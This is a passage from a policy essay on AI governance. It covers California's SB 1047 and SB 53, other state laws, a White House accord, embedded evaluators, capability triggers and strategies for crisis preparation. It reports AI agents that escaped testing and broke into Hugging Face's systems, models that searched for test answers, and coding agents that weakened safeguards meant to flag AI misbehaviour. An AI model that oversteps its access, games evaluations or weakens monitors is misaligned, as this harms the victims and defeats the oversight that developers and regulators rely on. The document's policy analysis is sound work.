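The experts' emphasis on enforcement challenges the EU's idea of how to write a lasting law. The Act's drafters had tried to avoid naming particular technologies and had provided for supervised testing of new products, but neither measure helped when the standards were late. Enforcement doesn't account for everything that went wrong, though, because the original draft also had a gap in its scope. If negotiators had not added the rules on general-purpose models, even excellent inspectors would have had little authority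 over ChatGPT's developer.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes such as mass deaths from a cyberattack or an engineered germ. The legislature passed it in August. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did many investors and academics, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, so it could restrict harmless uses of large models while ignoring small models in dangerous settings.

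Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. The report adopted the motto "trust but verify" and set out eight principles. Under these principles, developers should publish more about their models, outsiders should be able to check developers' claims, employees who report dangers should have legal protection, and the state should collect reports of harm after a model's release.

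Bommasani and colleagues also argued that evidence-based policy should draw on prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm, because early choices about a technology can be hard to undo. But they considered the science of testing AI immature, so they recommended policies that would generate better evidence for later laws.

The senator drew on the study when he expanded a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

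| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Before release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
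| Outside audits | Yearly | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mostly a law about information, but it makes one kind of promise enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The company still decides how strict the framework is. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the largest developers, since Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its September 2026 rate of revenue.

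The law's definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a company might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another firm's computers without hurting anyone. An incident of this kind alarmed the White House nine months after the law took effect.

Most of the SB 1047 duties that SB 53 dropped, such as the ban on risky releases, would have let somebody stop a developer before it caused harm. Dropping them made SB 53 acceptable to companies and to Governor Newsom. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53.

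### New York, Illinois and the response in Congress

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and higher for later ones. The Paypers, a financial technology news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that registration had opened.

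Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, includes a duty that California had dropped. It requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company is ignoring its published safety plan but cannot stop a release.

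Congress could override these laws before some of them have much effect. A draft bill by Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill also contains federal safety rules for frontier models, though one safety group said it did too little about advanced AI. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a federal law that would give the government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

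### The White House accord

The 2026 agreement between Trump and the heads of six AI companies followed incidents rather than forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that year that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Under the agreement, signed on 29 September, the companies would set up internal controls, work with independent auditors and try to prevent their tools from accessing systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

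Trump's AI "constitution" is one page long, and he called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but promised only to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review their compliance (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor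 model safety’*).

Much of this repeats earlier promises. In 2023 fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing by outside experts before release, and Apple joined them the next year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that safety claims still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had selected. The accord doesn't solve this problem, because each company hires its own auditor.

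The government's side of the arrangement is a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's name for AI. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The group warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it plans a system for companies to report security failures and has commissioned a study of AI risks. Its first meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Officials did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

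The accord was much quicker to arrange than a law. California needed almost two years from the introduction of SB 1047 until SB 53 took effect. But a company could break the accord without paying a fine, and the administration would have to punish it some other way.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some companies have also let outsiders examine their work more closely than any of these laws requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a testing organisation, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

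In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements improve on testing a finished model from outside, because an assessor with inside access can see whether staff follow the safety plan, how managers respond to warnings, and what the company is doing with unreleased models.

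METR has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner works for a regulator that can limit a bank's business or close it, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR can publish a damning report but cannot delay a model's release, and its access depends on a company that might find the report inconvenient. The threat of publicity may still influence companies that are trying to win customers and investors, provided that the redactions are as narrow as Anthropic says.

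### The proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

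An agreement of this kind would need a measure that rival companies could check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a passage, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 would have a perplexity of (0.0625)^(−1/2), or 4, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The measure is attractive because anyone can calculate it from a fixed set of texts, and it has usually fallen as developers have built larger models.

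Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while building a more dangerous system.

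Kaplan's objection is serious. The 1899 declaration on gas shells had a similar problem, because it left armies free to release the same gas from cylinders. A better agreement would probably combine several tests, including tests of what models can do as agents, and let the parties replace any test that companies had learned to pass too easily. Bommasani and colleagues gave similar advice about legal thresholds.

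The exchange is still notable because the proposal would require companies to hold back products. It came from a company that would have to obey the limits, and a leading competitor responded by discussing how to measure them. The proposal is not yet binding, and the companies have not agreed on the limits, on who would judge the safeguards, or on what would happen to a developer that refused to join. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also need protection from competition law.

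### The case for gathering information first

Most of these institutions gather information. There is a good argument for starting there, because legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, overlooked general-purpose models. An institute can study whatever companies build next without waiting for legislators to amend a law.

Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that rules against future dangers attract organised opposition because they impose burdens immediately, while their benefits are distant and uncertain. To win support, campaigners may also emphasise frightening scenarios that do not happen when predicted. Leicht thought this had happened with AI and biological weapons, and that officials became more sceptical of later warnings. SB 1047 left behind a network of opponents who could quickly mobilise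 against the next bill. He considered the safety institutes the main success of the first two years, because they built expertise and credibility with little political backlash, for use when the dangers became more concrete.

California's SB 53 supports part of this argument. Legislators passed this transparency law after the defeat of a bill that could have stopped model releases. New York adopted similar rules, and Illinois then added audits. Each law was easier to defend because the previous one had not driven companies away.

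Events in Washington are less encouraging. The rogue agents of 2026 caused the sort of moderate harm that Leicht expected would make people take AI risks more seriously. By then the American institute had been studying models for more than two years, but the administration responded with a voluntary accord. Britain has had a respected institute for three years and still has no AI law that the institute's work could inform.

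Leicht accepts that waiting is harder to defend if dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, with no smaller accidents first. Even if they appear gradually, a legislature that starts drafting only when the evidence is clear might need two years, at California's pace, to bring a modest law into force.

Gathering information first is therefore reasonable only if governments can be sure of getting it and have a way to act on it. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times, which could give governments a way to act on the UN panel's findings. At the national level, a legal right of access to models would be a modest next step. Britain's first factory inspectors also collected facts for later laws, but they could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

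## Four views on how to prepare institutions for more advanced AI

Most of the AI institutions that governments and companies have built since 2023 can gather information about developers but cannot stop them. People who want stronger institutions disagree about when to build them. Some would write binding rules now, based on forecasts. Others would prepare plans and wait for a crisis to make them politically possible. A third group would adopt rules that take effect only when tests find a dangerous ability. A fourth would focus on making society more resilient and respond to harm as it appears. A government can combine these strategies, but officials have limited time and goodwill, and the best use of both depends on how fast AI improves and whether its early failures are small.

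### Binding rules now

The case for acting now is that technology may advance faster than institutions can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 passing ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

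Technological change would speed up, but people would still think and argue at their usual pace, and legislatures would keep their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments could not pass a flawed law and correct it later, as Parliament did with the factories.

Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows which country or company will lead, because each then has a reason to accept limits on whoever does. The history of the atomic bomb supports this, since negotiations began only after one side had the weapon.

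Besides regulation, MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to start designing laws on the rights of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. Binding safety rules also have some support inside the industry. Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and hoped companies would slow down voluntarily. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same week, that the law should require companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

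The main objection comes from Leicht, who argues that laws against AI abilities nobody has yet seen tend to lose politically. He adds that campaigners for such laws need allies, who bring their own opponents. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed California's SB 1047, which made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to slow the adoption of AI. When campaigners instead proposed tests that leading developers also favoured, other critics accused them of helping big companies write their own rules.

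Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, also thinks it is too early to know what to write. He expects some years between the wide use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He argues that governments will understand the problem and have enough public support to act only in that interval. Until then, he would protect their ability to make good decisions, which mass unemployment or fear of a rival's AI could badly damage.

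But waiting uses up lead time, and Leicht's plan works only if the interval is long enough. If the interval lasted two years, a legislature that began on the first day and worked at California's pace would finish just before superintelligence arrived. Leicht accepts that his argument does not suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, the scenario that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse.

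The political record is also more mixed than Leicht's argument implies. After SB 1047 failed, three states passed weaker laws, largely because of forecasts. Without waiting for a disaster, legislators have been willing to make developers disclose information, but much less willing to let officials stop a release.

### Plans ready for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that international governance of AI has failed because the main players do not want to be bound, "not due to a lack of foresight". The United States is trying to protect its industry, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes too damaging. They want governments to be ready for a crisis, though they do not wish for one.

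Their most detailed example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Governments responded with tougher capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board, but they acted mostly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed. It also helped that every major economy suffered at once and that regulators understood how the panic spread. An AI crisis, by contrast, could hurt one country while its rivals gained, and investigators might take months to work out why a model had behaved as it did.

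Wilkinson and colleagues recommend several preparations:

- draft agreements that include limits governments have already accepted
- a formal crisis role for the AI safety and security institutes, with money to pay for it
- technical means of shutting down or repairing a model quickly
- private channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotlines.

Chatham House, the think tank that published their report, wants the draft agreements to be modular, so negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis. It also advises them to use existing enforcement bodies where they can.

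American history offers some support for this approach. The blogger gabsherm notes in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. In 2020, a commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity, nine months before the public learned that hackers had compromised software from the firm SolarWinds. Congress drew heavily on those recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. This last example also shows a risk of the approach, because a crisis helps whoever has a proposal ready, even if the proposal is bad.

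Some writers on AI policy use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, a book or a striking demonstration could cause such a moment. Company leaders might reach it years before voters do, and some groups might never reach it. There could be little time to act afterwards, because an AI system that can frighten a government into taking such measures may be only slightly less capable than one that could do permanent damage.

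In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that a useful shock will arrive. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first successful attack could come from a determined group and be enormous. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses could build up through slightly fewer openings each year, with no single month bad enough to alarm anyone.

Even if a shock came, people might miss AI's part in it. After an attack on a power grid, officials would tighten grid security, and investigators might discover only much later that a model had helped the attackers. A shock could also promote the wrong remedy. If a fake video of a minister caused a market panic, legislators would regulate fake videos. Leicht compares such remedies to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. He expects the first big shock to matter most, because parties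 and officials will have taken sides before the next one.

Leicht still wants people to prepare for shocks, especially by getting better at tracing AI's role in harm. He disagrees with Wilkinson and colleagues mostly about how much to rely on a crisis. Their historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because they study three famous crises and say little about how many others changed nothing. The ozone treaty also complicates their argument, because governments had agreed to negotiate before most of them knew about the Antarctic hole, although the hole did strengthen the treaty.

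An event in July 2026 partly tested both views. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) asked whether this would finally lead to regulation. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) reports that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models.

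The incident was a shock that people knew AI had caused, and legislators had proposals almost immediately. But the White House responded ten weeks later with a voluntary accord. The incident may have been too mild to open a policy window, since Hugging Face stopped the attack before it did much damage. Public Citizen (2026), an American campaign group, instead urged Congress in a letter on 29 July to act before a worse disaster forced it to.

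Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, judge that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the public might never have learned of it if the companies hadn't chosen to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue for stronger requirements to share such information. Anyone whose strategy depends on a crisis needs those requirements in place first, because an accident can't change the minds of people who never hear about it.

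### Rules that take effect when a capability appears

A legislature can also turn the developers' if-then commitments into law by passing a rule that takes effect only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without help. The rule costs companies little until then, which should weaken their opposition, and officials do not have to start negotiating in an emergency.

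Banking offers a precedent. After the financial crisis, regulators began scoring the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. Banks that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that people who rehearsed an AI crisis also prioritized agreeing in advance on thresholds for escalation.

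The trigger has to come well before the danger, since safeguards take time to install and developers do not test continuously. If an ability grows by doubling at a steady rate, then

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(s + g)/d),

where s is the time needed to install the safeguards, g is the longest gap between tests and d is the doubling time. Suppose the safeguards take four months, developers test every two months and the ability doubles every three months. The trigger should then be at 2^(−6/3), or a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every six months, half the dangerous level would be early enough. The formula fails if the ability appears suddenly, and setting the trigger low means restricting some models that would never have become dangerous.

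OpenAI has tried something similar on itself. On 7 August 2026, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities, as defined in its safety framework. It then restricted work on Astra to more secure computer systems. In the following week, the computing power researchers used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. So a trigger can work within days when the organisation that runs the test also controls the model.

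But for every 100 chips moved off work on Astra, about 85 went to work on other models, and the total across the workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers switching to models that the restrictions did not cover. A trigger attached to one model may therefore make that model safer without slowing a company's research much. To slow the research itself, legislators would have to make the rule cover computing power too.

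The most serious difficulty is measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Once the best models pass nearly every task in a test, the test cannot distinguish between them. Harder tasks can take a skilled person days or weeks, so measuring human performance on them costs much more.

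A model can also cheat on a test. The models that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do, so the test itself created a danger. A law that requires more testing of this kind should therefore set security standards for it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that rules covering every model above a fixed threshold become harder to enforce as training costs fall. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another firm claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more and smaller developers cross the threshold, until officials can no longer monitor them all. A threshold that covered only the few most capable models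 would be easier to enforce, but dangerous models would drop out of its scope as newer ones overtook them, even though they would be no safer than before.

### Resilience and response to observed harm

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to put more effort into adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm from AI without changing which AI abilities exist or who has them. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and limit who can open sensitive files. It could also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who got in would not know which designs were real.

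The same approach applies to larger threats. Hospitals can keep backup power in case someone attacks the grid, and electoral authorities can investigate manipulation and in extreme cases rerun a vote. In the paper's terms, a society is resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Much of this is useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly argues for policies that do not depend on one forecast being right. Its scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement.

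In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They argue that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their failures.

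Garfinkel argues that if AI advances gradually, people will meet mild versions of a problem before severe ones, and institutions will have time to form in response. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that societies eventually governed every earlier technological revolution through new norms and institutions. That record offers limited reassurance because it can only include transitions that humanity survived. Makrehchi also recommends capability thresholds, independent audits and kill switches for the most extreme uses.

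The Hugging Face incident gives some support to resilience, because the victim's own security worked faster than the developer's controls. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. According to Covino and colleagues, Hugging Face also said that safeguards on leading companies' models, though meant to prevent attacks, had made it harder to defend itself.

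Governments can also respond to harm without waiting for new laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. The state wants a court to order safeguards, according to a report linked in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Adaptation can be very slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that some AI harms could become permanent if nobody stops them early, and they present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI, not a replacement. Garfinkel's argument has a similar limit, because gradual progress helps only if institutions can keep up with it, and Parliament did not keep up with the factories. A change can also be so gradual that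 nobody reacts, as in Leicht's example of slow job losses.

### The lead-time test applied to AI

The rule of thumb given earlier compares lead time with the time needed to build an institution. Applying it to AI requires an event to measure against, and OpenAI has named one, the completion of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had already built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. EconoTimes reports the company's later estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human help:

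| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

The next table compares March 2028 with the dates of some of the main legal duties. The last row is a projection based on the 23 months between the introduction of California's first bill and the start of its current law.

| Measure | Begins | Compared with March 2028 |
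|---|---|---|
| California's safety plans and incident reports | January 2026 | 26 months before |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | 19 months before |
| New York's safety plans and incident reports | January 2027 | 14 months before |
| Most EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 | 3 months before |
| Illinois's yearly audits | 2028 | 2 months before at the earliest |
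| EU duties for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028 | 5 months after |
| A new law introduced in January 2027, at California's pace | December 2028 | 9 months after |

Developers will therefore have to publish safety plans well before OpenAI's target date, but Illinois's auditors will have had at most about two months to work by then. OpenAI first announced its target in autumn 2025. A legislature that had started work then, at California's pace, would have had a law in force by about September 2027, six months before the target date. If it started in January 2027 instead, the law would take effect nine months after the target date.

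This favours measures that need no new law or are already drafted, and weakens the case for starting a large new statute and expecting it to pass in time. The European Commission can use its existing powers, companies can let auditors start before the law requires it, and safety institutes can agree on triggers now. A late law could still matter if OpenAI misses its target or if automated research turns out to be less dangerous at first than people fear.

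The comparison could mislead. March 2028 is a company's goal, and companies often miss their goals. The system would also work under human supervision, so completing it would not in itself be a disaster or a loss of control. The system matters because it could shorten the time before more dangerous systems arrive.

The success rates are also an imperfect measure of AI progress. OpenAI cautions that they do not isolate changes in ability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. A straight line through 23 and 46 per cent would reach 100 per cent in about March 2028, which matches OpenAI's target only by coincidence. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs models for users. According to OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the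 successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Research involves more than finishing tasks that take a few hours. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. As agents take over the easier work, the parts they do badly will take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research. A shortage of computing power may also limit it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate the length of task that AI can handle in practice. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents managed inside the company, and 41 times as long for Google's. If he is right, the lead time may be longer than the benchmarks imply.

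Other evidence suggests that the danger could come sooner. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, and companies use their newest models internally before the public knows about them. Existing agents already cause trouble. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

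The legal dates are just as easy to misread, because a duty can begin on time and accomplish nothing if the regulator lacks staff or the rule covers the wrong thing. Most of the EU's high-risk duties, for example, would do little about an AI system that helps to design its successor inside a laboratory. California's rules address this risk more directly. They require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the state has no power to make a company stop that use.

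### Whether AI could speed up institution-building

If AI could speed up the work of governments as it is starting to speed up AI research, the time needed to build an institution might shrink along with the lead time. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to develop AI tools for forecasting, advice and negotiation now, so that governments have tested the tools before needing them. They would also remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

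There is some evidence that such tools can help. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and said the tool sorted them into themes almost exactly as officials had. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups of British participants discussed political questions, and an AI system drafted statements meant to express each group's shared views. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

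The experiment is encouraging, but the participants had little to lose by agreeing. Baruch and Gromyko understood each other's positions well enough in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and a better-worded statement would not have changed that. A government that fears its rival will cheat needs inspectors or some other way to check. AI might help design such checks, but nobody has shown that it can persuade governments to accept them.

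Much of the delay also comes from steps that better drafting cannot shorten. Suppose officials spend six months researching and drafting a law and another 18 on negotiations, votes and notice periods. If AI made the research and drafting ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 24 months to 18.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a real example from 2020. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice.

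Legislators could shorten such periods, but notice periods give outsiders time to find mistakes and object, and a legislature that removed them to keep up with AI would probably write worse laws. AI could help outsiders read a bill faster, but it would also help companies produce more objections to it. The companies would have an advantage at first, because they have the newest models and the staff who know how to use them.

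AI seems most likely to save time in enforcement, where AI agents could read incident reports, compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan and help a small agency monitor many developers. The agents could also make mistakes that nobody catches, or overlook problems in systems closely related to their own. Inspectors would need to check their work, so governments could start hiring and training those inspectors now.
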